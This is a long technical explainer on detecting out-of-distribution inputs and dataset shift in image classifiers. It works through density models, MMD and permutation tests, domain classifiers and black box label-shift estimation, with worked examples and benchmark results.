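**Outlier exposure.** Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using photographs from 597 other classes as outliers. Training with them improved the detection of most foreign datasets, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. The altered pictures mentioned earlier, on which accuracy fell by more than 10%, included two other collections of photographs from the same classes and CIFAR-10 pictures with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise. The outliers covered such a wide range of pictures that training probably also lowered the classifier's confidence on unfamiliar versions of its own classes.

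**An extra class.** Li and colleagues tested how closely the training outliers have to resemble later ones. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "none of these" class, and then showed it the remaining classes of CIFAR-100, an image dataset with a hundred classes. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups or skyscrapers.

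**Larger models.** Models with more parameters and more varied training data learn more features, so they are more likely to learn one that separates dogs from cats. Li and colleagues found that this helps, but slowly. Even with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5% (an AUROC below 0.95). With the same model, the MSP accepted 56% of ImageNet-OOD, and the largest raw score accepted 45%. The best real detector was still much worse than the oracle, so larger models don't solve the problem of irrelevant features.

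Some of the improvement may come from models having already seen the test classes. The photographs in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that developers often use for pretraining. Li and colleagues found that detection jumped suddenly for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, while their accuracy on ordinary photographs barely changed. The test therefore can't measure how well these models would reject classes that are new to them.

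### Would a density model settle the matter?

A density model estimates p(x), which is only the denominator of the ratio that determines how likely an input is to be foreign. Li and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show what can go wrong. Ordinary inputs follow N(0, 1), a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and foreign inputs follow N(2, 1), the same curve shifted to the right. The ratio is then

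p(x | foreign) / p(x) = exp(2x − 2)

The ratio of foreign to ordinary density rises with x, so an ideal detector rejects large values. A detector that uses a perfect model of the ordinary density rejects values far from 0 in either direction, because x = 3 and x = −3 have the same density, about 0.0044. Rejecting −3 is a mistake, because it is about 3,000 times less probable under the foreign distribution than under the ordinary one, while 3 is 55 times as probable.

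Now suppose the model is a bell curve with the wrong mean, μ, far below zero. It describes the ordinary inputs terribly. But its density falls steadily as x increases over the range in question, so it ranks the inputs in exactly the right order. The AUROCs can be worked out from the formula, and it is worth adding a case in which the foreign inputs lie on the other side:

| Mean of the density model | AUROC for foreign inputs from N(2, 1) | AUROC for foreign inputs from N(−2, 1) |
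|---|---|---|
| μ = 0 (correct) | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| μ far below 0 (wrong) | 0.921 | 0.079 |

The second column supports Li and colleagues' point that a better model of the ordinary data can be a worse detector. The third column shows that the wrong model is the better detector only if the foreign inputs happen to lie on the right side. If nobody knows which side that is, the correct model is the safer choice, so the example doesn't show that density models are useless.

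Density also depends on how the data are represented. For example, measuring brightness on a logarithmic scale changes the density of each picture and can change the order in which a detector ranks the pictures. The ratio of two distributions' densities for the same picture stays the same.

Another problem is that, in high dimensions, the point with the highest density may never occur. Suppose each of the 784 pixel values in an MNIST-sized picture follows N(0, 1) independently. The density is highest where every value is 0, but nearly all pictures lie about √784 = 28 units away from that point. A detector could instead test whether an input is typical. The all-zero picture is extremely unusual in its distance from zero but ordinary in its average value, so someone has to choose which properties to test. Li and colleagues argue that this choice can be arbitrary.

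The same conflict appeared in practice. Deliberately making a density model of ImageNet features less accurate steadily improved its detection of ImageNet-OOD. A diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures, failed badly at detecting textures because it could often reconstruct them accurately without having trained on them. It did reasonably well on photographs of plants and animals.

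### What a single number leaves out

Jaziri and colleagues extend the argument to every detector that reduces an input to one number. Many images of different digits get the same MSP, say 97%. If 1s become more common among those images and 7s rarer, while the number of inputs at each MSP stays the same, the stream has changed but the distribution of the MSP hasn't, so no threshold rejects more inputs than before. Jaziri and colleagues prove that under mild conditions such hidden changes exist for any single score, and that two different ones can produce the same distribution of scores. The proof doesn't show how often these changes occur.

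Their own detector, DISC, uses many numbers instead. It adds different amounts of noise to a picture, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and compares the results using measures of pixel error, structure and texture. With ImageNet as the ordinary data, DISC had an average AUROC of 0.740, compared with 0.640 for the Mahalanobis distance. With CIFAR-10, DISC scored slightly lower than the Mahalanobis distance, at 0.826 against 0.842.

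DISC's larger gain was in identifying the kind of foreign input, a task for which it needs labelled examples. On ImageNet, a small network identified the kind 62% of the time using DISC's measurements, compared with 34% using the combined scores of ten other detectors. On CIFAR-10, the figure was about 71% with either.

### The invisible gorilla

Working with skin lesions, Anthony and colleagues found that most detectors are worse at spotting foreign marks that look unlike the object the classifier has learned to judge than marks that resemble it. This contradicts the usual assumption that inputs become easier to detect as they become less like the training data. They named the weakness after a psychology experiment in which people count basketball passes between players in white shirts, and many fail to notice someone in a black gorilla suit walking past.

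In photographs of skin lesions, the Mahalanobis distance detected red ink, which is similar in colour to the lesions, better than black ink, with an AUROC 31.5% higher. Photographs with different coloured artefacts might also have differed in other ways, so Anthony and colleagues digitally recoloured the colour charts in some of the photographs. They turned red, orange and yellow charts black, and gave the others the colour of an average lesion. Most detectors still did worse on charts whose colour was unlike that of the lesions.

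An experiment on chest X-rays gives better evidence of the cause. Anthony and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear as bright areas, and then added small squares of varying brightness to the X-rays. On average, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was about 6% lower for the darkest squares than for the brightest. When they trained new classifiers on pictures in which the heart had been darkened, the AUROC was instead about 4% lower for the brightest squares. Both tests used the same kind of square, so the difference came from the features the classifiers had learned to use.

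The effect varied between the 40 methods. Across the real ink marks and colour charts on skin photographs, AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 percentage points for feature-based methods and 1.5 for confidence-based ones. However, a smaller drop doesn't mean that a method detects better. On colour charts, the best feature-based method still had an AUROC of 0.955 for dissimilar colours, while no confidence-based method exceeded 0.77 for either group.

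The effect also appeared in photographs of industrial products. A method that measures the distance to the nearest training examples in feature space had an AUROC of 0.71 for ink of a similar colour on metal nuts and 0.37 for other colours, which is worse than guessing. This test included only 16 photographs with ink, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Anthony and colleagues argue that this happens because differences in colour tend to lie in directions where the features of ordinary photographs already vary a lot. The Mahalanobis distance gives such differences little weight, as in the earlier example with standard deviations of 3 and 1. They found a moderate correlation (0.47) between how much the features varied along a direction and how well that direction separated the two groups of colours.

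One remedy, randomly changing the colours of the training pictures, helped some detectors and harmed others, and strong changes reduced the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points. A second remedy, removing the five directions most sensitive to colour, worked better and clearly narrowed the gap for several feature-based methods. The directions were identified using colour charts and tested on ink, so the correction transferred to another kind of mark, but finding them required examples of foreign marks in different colours.

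### Where rejection works well

On some benchmarks, detection is much better than these failures suggest. Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025), in *COOkeD*, compared methods on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark. With ImageNet as the ordinary data, the "near" foreign sets contain similar-looking photographs of other classes, while the "far" sets include textures, plants and animals. These are some of the AUROCs:

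| Method | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| SCALE, applied to an already trained classifier | 0.814 | 0.965 |
| NegLabel, based on a vision-language model | 0.779 | 0.948 |
| COOkeD, a combination of three classifiers | 0.817 | 0.952 |

One leaderboard entry, CombOOD, has a reported score of 0.952 even on the near sets, but Humblot-Renaux and colleagues left it out of their wider tests because of problems with its implementation.

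NegLabel and COOkeD use CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with short texts such as "a photo of a cat" and chooses the closest, so it needs no training on the classes in question. NegLabel adds words that are very different from the class names and rejects pictures that match those words better. The added words act as a "none of these" class, which NegLabel builds without any foreign images.

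Li and colleagues' main objection concerns classifiers trained only on their own classes. It applies less to CLIP, which has learned from captions about far more than cats and trucks and so probably has features that distinguish a dog from both. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally helps.

But CLIP's advantage depends on the subject. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested it on close-up textures, which its training captions seem to have covered poorly. With some textures as the known classes and others as foreign, no earlier CLIP-based method had an AUROC above 0.70. A medium-sized version of NegLabel got 0.55, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing.

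COOkeD averages the probabilities from three classifiers: CLIP, an ordinary classifier, and a simple classifier trained on CLIP's features. It rejects an input when the average is spread over many classes. This combines the ordinary classifier's training on the particular subject with CLIP's broader training. On the textures, COOkeD reached 0.79 with the same version of CLIP.

*Vision Also You Need* (2026) uses a conversation with a multimodal language model and reports further gains over CLIP-based methods, including on image datasets of birds, cars, food and pets.

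Even the best methods do worse when they must also accept altered pictures of known classes. When Humblot-Renaux and colleagues included corrupted and restyled photographs among the ordinary inputs, SCALE's average AUROC on ImageNet fell from 0.889 to 0.768, and COOkeD's from 0.885 to 0.754.

Good results on photographs may not carry over to other settings either. For *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) used an industrial sorting machine to photograph more than three million small objects as they fell. In one task, the classifier has to distinguish 12 kinds of wheat and reject foreign inputs, which range from other foods to glass, stones, unrelated photographs and synthetic images. The researchers tested 22 methods that work with an already trained classifier and concluded that detecting even very different inputs remains unsolved.

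### When the benchmark is at fault

A detector can score badly because the benchmark's labels are wrong. Balachandran, an independent researcher, tested a detector on scanned documents and got an AUROC of 0.326, far below guessing. The benchmark labelled memos as foreign, but both the classifier's training data and the detector's reference data included memos, so the detector was penalised for correctly accepting them. After Balachandran removed the memos from training and refitted everything, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

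Balachandran describes the finding as complementary to that of Li and colleagues. This benchmark error can be corrected, whereas Li and colleagues describe a limitation that remains on clean benchmarks. In Balachandran's study, the gap between detectors with and without foreign examples appeared after the correction, which supports Li and colleagues' view.

Benchmark errors can also exaggerate the number of foreign inputs that a method misses, because a detector may be right to accept some pictures labelled as foreign. Krumpl and colleagues note that one foreign class in a common ImageNet benchmark, hayfields, overlaps with the known class "hay", and that photographs of the sky sometimes contain aeroplanes.

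### Can "meaningless" be learned as a class?

Li and colleagues say that an "anything else" class works only if its members share a common structure. Static meets this condition if each of the 784 pixels in a picture takes a random brightness between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The picture's average brightness is then almost always close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A rule that rejects pictures with an average between 0.45 and 0.55 would catch practically all of this static. It would reject few digits, because most of a digit picture is black background.

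The rule would miss an entirely black picture from a dead camera, or a black picture with scattered white dots. Each of these has a simple structure, but they share little except that no digit is visible. A picture is "meaningless" here because it lacks a digit, and pictures can lack a digit in countless ways. A network trained on the first kind of static could learn much the same rule about brightness and fail on the other two.

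The experiments are consistent with this. Classifiers trained on Gupta and colleagues' scrambled sentences or Li and colleagues' outlier photographs still failed to reject some other kinds of foreign input. Neither experiment rules out that a much wider range of examples would work better, though Li and colleagues' results suggest that it could also make the classifier less accurate on altered pictures of its own classes.

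A narrower class is more realistic. The developers of a digit reader can collect pictures from loose cables, covered lenses and dead cameras, and train the classifier to recognise each fault. For faults they haven't foreseen, they can add a score that requires no foreign examples. A hidden layer may be a better place to compute it than the output layer. In Guglielmo and Masana's tests with photographs as the ordinary data, the energy at the output detected handwritten digits with an AUROC of 0.943, while the best hidden layer reached 0.999. Static also differs from ordinary pictures in simple visual patterns, so an earlier layer might detect it well too. But the developers would have to choose that layer before knowing what the next fault will look like.

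## How does a statistical test detect that a batch of inputs has shifted?

A shift detector also has to measure something before anyone knows what will change. It usually compares a window of new inputs with the reference data in three steps:

1. Reduce each input to a few numbers, such as the classifier's ten probabilities.
2. Calculate a test statistic, a single number that grows with the difference between the two sets.
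3. Work out the p-value and raise an alarm if it falls below the chosen limit.

Rabanser and colleagues used the training data only to learn the dimensionality reduction, and compared the new inputs with a separate reference set. A classifier tends to be more confident on pictures from its own training set, so comparing new inputs with those pictures could raise an alarm even without a shift.

### Why not compare the raw images?

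An MNIST picture consists of 784 pixel values, and a difference that would be obvious in one number can get lost among 784. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, give a formula for how well the best possible test can do in a simple case. Both distributions are bell curves in d dimensions with the same known spread, and only their means may differ. If the difference is small, the power depends on

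nΨ² / √(8d)

where n is the number of inputs from each distribution and Ψ is the distance between the means, measured in standard deviations. If d rises from 32 to 784 while Ψ stays the same, √d grows about fivefold, so the test needs about five times as many inputs for the same power.

The formula describes the worst case, in which nobody knows the direction of the difference. Someone who knew that only one pixel could change would test that pixel and ignore the other 783. A good reduction gives some of the same benefit by keeping the numbers that are likely to change.

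Kernel tests, which compare inputs in pairs, once had a reputation for working well in high dimensions. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) attributes this partly to unfair experiments. If an experimenter moves the mean by 1 in every dimension, the shift gets easier to detect as dimensions are added, because each one provides more evidence. When Reddi and colleagues moved the mean in only one dimension, the tests' power to detect the shift fell as dimensions were added, whatever kernel setting they chose.

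They describe the fall as polynomial. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) overstates the result by citing the published version of this work as showing that testing becomes exponentially harder. The test statistic, however, can shrink exponentially if the kernel's setting is badly chosen.

### What a reduction can hide

Rabanser and colleagues tried several ways of reducing each picture to fewer values. Three of them produced 32 numbers: principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the training pictures vary most; a random projection, which mixes the pixels in random proportions; and an autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture. They also tried using the classifier's own outputs, either its ten probabilities or its single predicted label.

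Any such reduction can hide a shift because it gives the same numbers to many different pictures, as do the single scores that Jaziri and colleagues examined. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this but suspect that shifts hidden this way are exceedingly unlikely unless somebody designs them. Roschewitz and colleagues' work on chest X-rays gives some reason to doubt that, because a test on the classifier's outputs missed nearly every change in the proportion of women.

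### One number at a time: the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two sets of single numbers. For any value z, let F_p(z) be the share of reference numbers that are at most z, and F_q(z) the same share for the new inputs. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

D = the largest value, over all z, of |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|

The test does not assume that the distributions have a particular shape, and it can detect changes in their spread as well as their average.

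Suppose a digit classifier gives "1" a probability above 0.5 for 10% of the reference pictures, but for 25% of a window of 100 new ones. At z = 0.5, the shares at or below z are 90% and 75%, a gap of 0.15. With a very large reference set, chance produces a gap above about 0.136 in only 5% of windows of 100, so the test reports a shift.

But the classifier has ten probabilities, so the detector runs ten tests. If they were independent and each had a false alarm rate of 5%, at least one would raise a false alarm 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the limit α by the number of tests K:

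raise an alarm if the smallest p-value is below α / K

The chance that at least one test raises a false alarm is at most the sum of the tests' separate chances, so the overall false-alarm rate stays at or below α no matter how the tests depend on one another.

The correction reduces each test's power to detect a shift. With ten tests, each has a limit of 0.005, which raises the critical gap for 100 pictures to about 0.173. A gap of 0.15 is then too small to count as a shift. With 200 pictures, the critical gap falls to about 0.122, and 0.15 is enough again.

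Rabanser and colleagues applied this test to the sixes in MNIST, whose training and test pictures most people assume have the same distribution. They found that the training sixes were rotated slightly to the right, a shift they judged harmless. The p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni limit of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is roughly 0.05 divided by 784, the number of pixels. So a test on raw pixels can detect a shift if there is plenty of data.

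Testing each feature separately can still miss a change in how the features occur together. Suppose two features are each high half of the time. In the reference data they are always high or low together, and in the new data one is always high when the other is low. Each feature on its own has the same distribution as before, so separate tests can't detect the shift, however many inputs they use.

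### Counting predicted classes: the chi-squared test

If the reduction keeps only the predicted label, the detector can count how often each label occurs. The chi-squared test compares these counts with the ones it would expect if both sets had the same mix of classes:

X² = Σ (O − E)² / E

O is an observed count, E is the expected count, and the sum runs over every class in both sets. In this example, the expected counts are in brackets:

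| | Predicted "1" | Any other digit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference data | 100 (109.1) | 900 (890.9) | 1,000 |
| New window | 20 (10.9) | 80 (89.1) | 100 |

The classifier predicted "1" for 120 of the 1,100 pictures, or 10.9%, so we would expect 10.9 such predictions in the window if nothing had shifted. Each observed count differs from its expected count by 9.1, which gives X² = 9.35. With two classes, X² exceeds 3.84 by chance only 5% of the time, so this is clear evidence of a shift (p ≈ 0.002).

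If all ten digits have their own column, the 5% limit rises to 16.9, because chance variation in every column adds to the total. This makes a change in one digit harder to detect, but nobody has to guess in advance which digit will change.

Predicted labels also don't include the classifier's confidence. If the digits are slightly blurred, the classifier may give them the same labels as before but with top probabilities of 70% instead of 99%. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the probabilities can detect this change, which the chi-squared test on the labels can't.

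### Several numbers at once: maximum mean discrepancy

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, describe a test that handles many numbers together. If p and q are the same, any function f has the same average under both. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is the largest difference in averages that any function in a chosen family F can produce:

MMD = the largest value, over all f in F, of (average of f under p − average of f under q)

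The family F determines which differences the test can detect. If F contained every function, it would include one that equals 1 on each reference input and 0 on each new one, so any two samples with no inputs in common would look completely different. The test would detect only changes in the mean if F contained only straight lines.

Gretton and colleagues use smooth functions that they build from a kernel, a formula for how similar two inputs are. A common choice is

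k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / σ)

which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for very different ones. The constant σ determines how quickly the similarity falls with distance. With this family there is no need to search for the best function, because the squared MMD has a direct estimate:

MMD² = (average k between reference inputs) + (average k between new inputs) − 2 × (average k between a reference input and a new one)

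The first two averages leave out the comparison of an input with itself. If p = q, inputs are on average as similar to the other set as to their own, and the terms roughly cancel.

With the kernel above, the true MMD is zero only if p and q are identical, so it can detect that the two features are no longer high at the same time. Not every kernel has this property. Gretton and colleagues mention that a polynomial kernel of degree two can't distinguish distributions with the same mean and variance.

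Testers often base σ on the median distance between the pooled inputs. Reddi and colleagues found that this works well for normal distributions with different means, where the true MMD² then shrinks only in proportion to 1/d as the number of dimensions, d, grows. If σ is too small, hardly any two inputs count as similar, and MMD² shrinks exponentially with d. The median is only a rule of thumb, because it was too small for Laplace distributions.

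### From MMD to a p-value

An MMD² of, for example, 0.02 means little on its own, and *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) notes that values from different kernels aren't comparable. According to *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025), kernel tests differ mainly in their statistic and in how they set the threshold. A popular way to set the threshold is the permutation test, which pools the two sets, randomly splits the pool into two sets of the original sizes, and recalculates MMD². If the distribution hasn't changed, the labels "reference" and "new" are arbitrary, so the random splits show how large MMD² gets by chance.

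Take reference inputs 0 and 1, new inputs 3 and 4, and σ = 1. There are three ways to divide these numbers into two pairs:

| Division | MMD² |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 against 3 and 4 (the actual one) | 0.73 |
| 0 and 4 against 1 and 3 | −0.35 |
| 0 and 3 against 1 and 4 | −0.38 |

The estimate can be negative even though the true value can't. The actual division has the highest MMD² of the three, but all three were equally likely, so the p-value is 1/3. With four inputs on each side there are 35 divisions, and the p-value can be as low as 1/35, or about 0.03.

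Larger sets have far too many divisions to try, so the tester draws B of them at random. *Modelling phylogeny in 16S rRNA gene sequencing datasets using string-based kernels* (2022) gives the formula for the p-value:

p-value = (1 + number of random divisions with an MMD at least as large as the actual one) / (B + 1)

The added 1 counts the actual division. If 13 of 2,000 random divisions reach the actual value, the p-value is 14/2,001, or 0.007.

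A permutation test keeps its false alarm rate at or below α for any number of inputs, even if it uses only a random sample of the possible divisions of the pooled inputs (*Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features*, 2024). This guarantee holds because the pooled inputs are exchangeable if nothing has changed, meaning that reordering them doesn't alter their joint distribution (*A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action*, 2026).

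Independent inputs from one distribution satisfy this condition, but consecutive video frames don't, because they resemble one another more than they resemble the reference data. The test can therefore raise an alarm even when the camera is working as usual. Testing one window after another also increases the number of false alarms, even with independent inputs.

The calculation is slow for large sets. Two sets of 1,000 inputs form about two million pairs, and every random division requires new averages. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) proposes a version that is hundreds of times faster but loses some power.

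### Why no test can guarantee detection

Gretton and colleagues prove that no test is guaranteed to detect every shift with a fixed number of inputs. Suppose someone draws 10,000 pictures from p and then builds q by choosing at random from those 10,000. The two distributions are very different, since q can never produce a new picture. But a window of 100 pictures from q contains no repeats about 61% of the time, and it then looks exactly like 100 fresh pictures from p to anyone who hasn't seen the 10,000.

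The example is artificial, but it shows why a test's power is always defined for a particular shift. The same test may detect blur from a batch of 50 pictures but miss a change in handwriting in a batch of 5,000.

### Training a classifier to tell old from new

A domain classifier learns which differences to look for. This second classifier has nothing to do with digits or diseases. Its two classes are "reference" and "new". Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure:

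1. Label the reference inputs 0 and an equal number of new inputs 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a held-out part.
3. Train the domain classifier on the training part.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out part.
5. Compare that accuracy with 50%.

If p = q, the labels are random and no classifier can do better than guessing on held-out inputs. The number of correct answers on N held-out inputs then follows the same binomial distribution as the number of heads in N fair coin tosses, so the accuracy has mean 0.5 and standard error 1 / (2√N). With 200 inputs the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so an accuracy above about 56% is significant at the 5% level.

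The earlier example, in which the share of elderly patients rises from 50% to 70%, shows what accuracy to expect. The best rule is to label every elderly patient "new" and every younger one "reference", which is right for 70% of the new patients and 50% of the old, or 60% overall. Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula gives the power for a true accuracy of 0.5 + ε:

power ≈ Φ((ε√N − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²))

Here Φ(a) is the probability that a standard bell curve produces a value below a, and z is 1.645 for a false alarm rate of 5%. For a domain classifier that is right 60% of the time (ε = 0.1), the power is:

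| Held-out inputs | Power |
|---|---|
| 50 | 41% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 89% |
| 400 | 99% |

These figures assume that the classifier has already learned the best rule from a separate set of inputs. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that using more data for training can raise the accuracy but leave fewer inputs for the test. A simple classifier needs less training but may miss complicated differences.

Ramdas and colleagues calculated how many more inputs a test needs when it relies on a classifier, using an example with bell curves. The required number grows with the dimension at the same rate as for the best possible test, but is larger by a constant factor. For weak differences in many dimensions, their formulas imply that a linear classifier with half of the data held out needs about 2.5 times as many inputs as the best possible test. They advise caution when data are scarce.

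Accuracy also discards information, because it counts a correct answer given with 51% confidence the same as one given with 99%. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) lists this loss of information and the need to set data aside as the two main drawbacks. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the classifier's probabilities instead. The classifier's odds that an input is new are proportional to q(x)/p(x), the same ratio that was multiplied together in the example of elderly patients.

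Sets of unequal size can also hide a shift. With 900 reference patients and 100 new ones, about 450 of the reference patients and 70 of the new ones are elderly. Elderly or not, a patient is then more likely to come from the reference set, so the most accurate rule is to label everybody "reference". That rule is right 90% of the time whether or not there has been a shift. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) suggests changing the classifier's cutoff so that errors on the two sets count equally.

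A domain classifier also helps to explain a detected shift. Rabanser and colleagues ranked the inputs by how confidently the classifier assigned them to the new set, and noticed that many of the most unusual pictures in MNIST were sixes. The ranking shows what is typical of the new data, but they stress that it doesn't determine whether any one input is out-of-distribution.

### Black box shift detection

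Lipton and colleagues imagine a hospital that trains a pneumonia classifier in August. That month, the classifier labels 0.1% of X-rays as pneumonia. In January, it labels 5% as pneumonia. The classifier hasn't changed, so its inputs must have. The hospital needs to know whether pneumonia is really more common and, if so, how common it is.

Their method needs only the classifier's predictions, which is why they call it black box shift detection. It makes three assumptions:

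- The shift is a label shift.
- Every class that occurs in deployment also occurred in training.
- The matrix C, defined below, is invertible.

Let y be the true class and ŷ the predicted one. The share of new inputs for which the classifier predicts class i is a sum over the true classes j:

q(ŷ = i) = Σⱼ q(ŷ = i | y = j) q(y = j)

Under label shift, the inputs within each true class look the same as before. A fixed classifier therefore makes the same mistakes at the same rates, and q(ŷ = i | y = j) equals p(ŷ = i | y = j). Developers can estimate these rates from labelled reference data. Written as a matrix C, with one column for each true class, they give

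q(predicted) = C q(true)

For the reference data, p(predicted) = C p(true) in the same way. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

q(predicted) − p(predicted) = C (q(true) − p(true))

If the true shares haven't changed, the right-hand side is zero, so the predicted shares haven't changed either. Conversely, an invertible matrix maps only the zero vector to zero, so if the predicted shares haven't changed, the true shares haven't either.

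A detector can test for a change in unobserved labels by applying a chi-squared test to the classifier's predicted labels or a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to its outputs, without comparing the images themselves.

### A worked example

Suppose a pneumonia classifier has these rates:

| | Patient has pneumonia | Patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier predicts pneumonia | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Classifier predicts healthy | 0.1 | 0.8 |

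In the reference data, half of the patients have pneumonia, and the classifier predicts pneumonia for 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 55% of patients. If the true share then rises to 80%, the predicted share becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%. In vector form, the true shares move from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2), and the predicted shares move from (0.55, 0.45) to (0.76, 0.24).

If the reference share is known exactly, the standard error for 100 patients is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. The 21-point rise is about 4.2 standard errors, which would almost never happen by chance.

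Inverting C recovers the true shares. For two classes this takes one line:

share with pneumonia = (0.76 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.8

The 0.2 is the share of people the classifier would label as having pneumonia if everyone were healthy, and 0.7 is how much that share would rise if everyone had the disease. After submitting their paper, Lipton and colleagues learned that epidemiologists had used the same idea in 1966 to correct the results of screening tests.

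The estimate is less certain than the alarm. With 100 patients, the estimate's standard error is about 6 percentage points, compared with 4 if doctors had diagnosed every patient correctly.

Even an inaccurate classifier can be used to detect the shift, but a better one makes it easier. In the example, a rise of 30 points in the true share becomes a rise of 0.7 × 30 = 21 points in the predicted share. If the classifier predicted pneumonia for 60% of patients who have it and 40% of those who don't, the predicted share would rise by only 6 points, or about 1.2 standard errors for 100 patients. If it predicted pneumonia equally often for both groups, C would not be invertible and the expected predicted share would stay the same however much the true share changed.

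C is also not invertible if the classifier never predicts some rare class. In that case, Lipton and colleagues suggest using the classifier's probabilities instead of its labels, or merging classes.

Lipton and colleagues also use the recovered shares to correct the classifier. They weight each class by its new share divided by its old one, here 1.6 for pneumonia and 0.4 for healthy patients. They then retrain the classifier with these weights, so mistakes on the class that has become more common count for more.

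### What happens without the assumptions?

A fixed classifier produces the same distribution of predictions whenever its inputs come from the same distribution, so a real difference in the predictions means that the inputs have changed, even if the shift isn't a label shift. But without label shift, the absence of a difference no longer proves that the inputs are unchanged, and inverting C can give the wrong class shares. For example, if blurred X-rays make healthy lungs look diseased, the calculation attributes the extra pneumonia predictions to a higher share of patients with pneumonia.

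New classes violate the assumption that every class in deployment occurred in training. If patients arrive with a lung disease that was absent from training, C has no column for it. Meaningless inputs such as static don't fit the label shift assumption because they have no true class. Someone could label them "healthy", but then "healthy" X-rays would no longer look the way they did in training.

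The consequences can be calculated for the same classifier. Suppose 20% of the pictures become static, while half of the real patients still have pneumonia. The result depends on how the classifier happens to label static:

| Share of static labelled pneumonia | Predicted share of pneumonia | Share after inverting C |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64% | 63% |
| 55% | 55% | 50% |
| 0% | 44% | 34% |

If the classifier labels all the static as pneumonia, the test correctly raises an alarm when the window is large enough. But the calculation then indicates an outbreak that doesn't exist, and reweighting would make the classifier even more likely to predict pneumonia. If it labels 55% of the static as pneumonia, the same share as among ordinary patients, a test on predicted labels detects nothing, however large the window is. The same applies to patients with a disease that isn't on the list.

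An impossible result can be a sign that something other than label shift has happened. If every picture is static and the classifier labels them all pneumonia, the recovered shares are 114% with pneumonia and −14% healthy. Label shift alone could not cause this, because even if every patient had pneumonia, the classifier would predict it only 90% of the time. But in small windows, chance can also push an estimate slightly below zero. Lipton and colleagues replace negative weights with zero before retraining, and a system that does this automatically should record the original values first.

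They also propose a direct check of the label shift assumption. It gives each reference input the weight of its class and uses MMD to compare the features of the weighted reference set with those of the new inputs. If only the labels have shifted, the two should match. If the classifier labels 55% of the static as pneumonia, both class weights are 1, so the check compares ordinary X-rays with a window that is one-fifth static. It can then detect the static that the predicted labels did not reveal, as long as the features distinguish static from lungs.

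## Which shift detectors work best, and how many inputs do they need?

No test is guaranteed to detect every shift, so researchers compare detectors by creating particular shifts and counting how many each one detects. Rabanser and colleagues established this approach using two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

The tests used 10,000 pictures from each collection as reference data and another 10,000 to create ten different shifts. Three shifts added random noise at different strengths, and three rotated, moved and enlarged the pictures, also at different strengths. One used adversarial changes, which are small changes calculated to make the classifier go wrong. Another removed pictures of one class, such as the 0s in MNIST. The last two changed the images and also either left out one class or included only one class.

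Each shift affected a tenth, half or all of the pictures concerned, and the researchers repeated every experiment with five random splits of the data. The detectors received between 10 and 10,000 pictures from the shifted set and raised an alarm if the p-value was below 0.05. This is the share of shifts that some of them detected:

| What the detector compares | Test | 10 inputs | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
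|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probabilities | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Features from an untrained autoencoder | MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | – |
| Predicted labels | Chi-squared | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Output of a domain classifier | Binomial | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The MMD tests stop at 1,000 inputs because their cost grows so quickly with the size of the window.

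The softmax probabilities gave the best results overall, and anyone who runs a classifier already has them. With 100 inputs, keeping only the predicted label instead of the probabilities lost more than half of the detections. The domain classifier trains on half of the new pictures, so with a window of ten it has only five to learn from. It did much better with larger windows but never matched the softmax test.

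Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that testing each number separately worked about as well as MMD, despite the strict Bonferroni correction. On the softmax probabilities, it worked considerably better than MMD, which detected only 50% of the shifts with 1,000 inputs.

### Size of the change and share of inputs affected

The averages conceal large differences between the shifts. These are the results of the softmax test for seven of the ten:

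| Shift | 10 inputs | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
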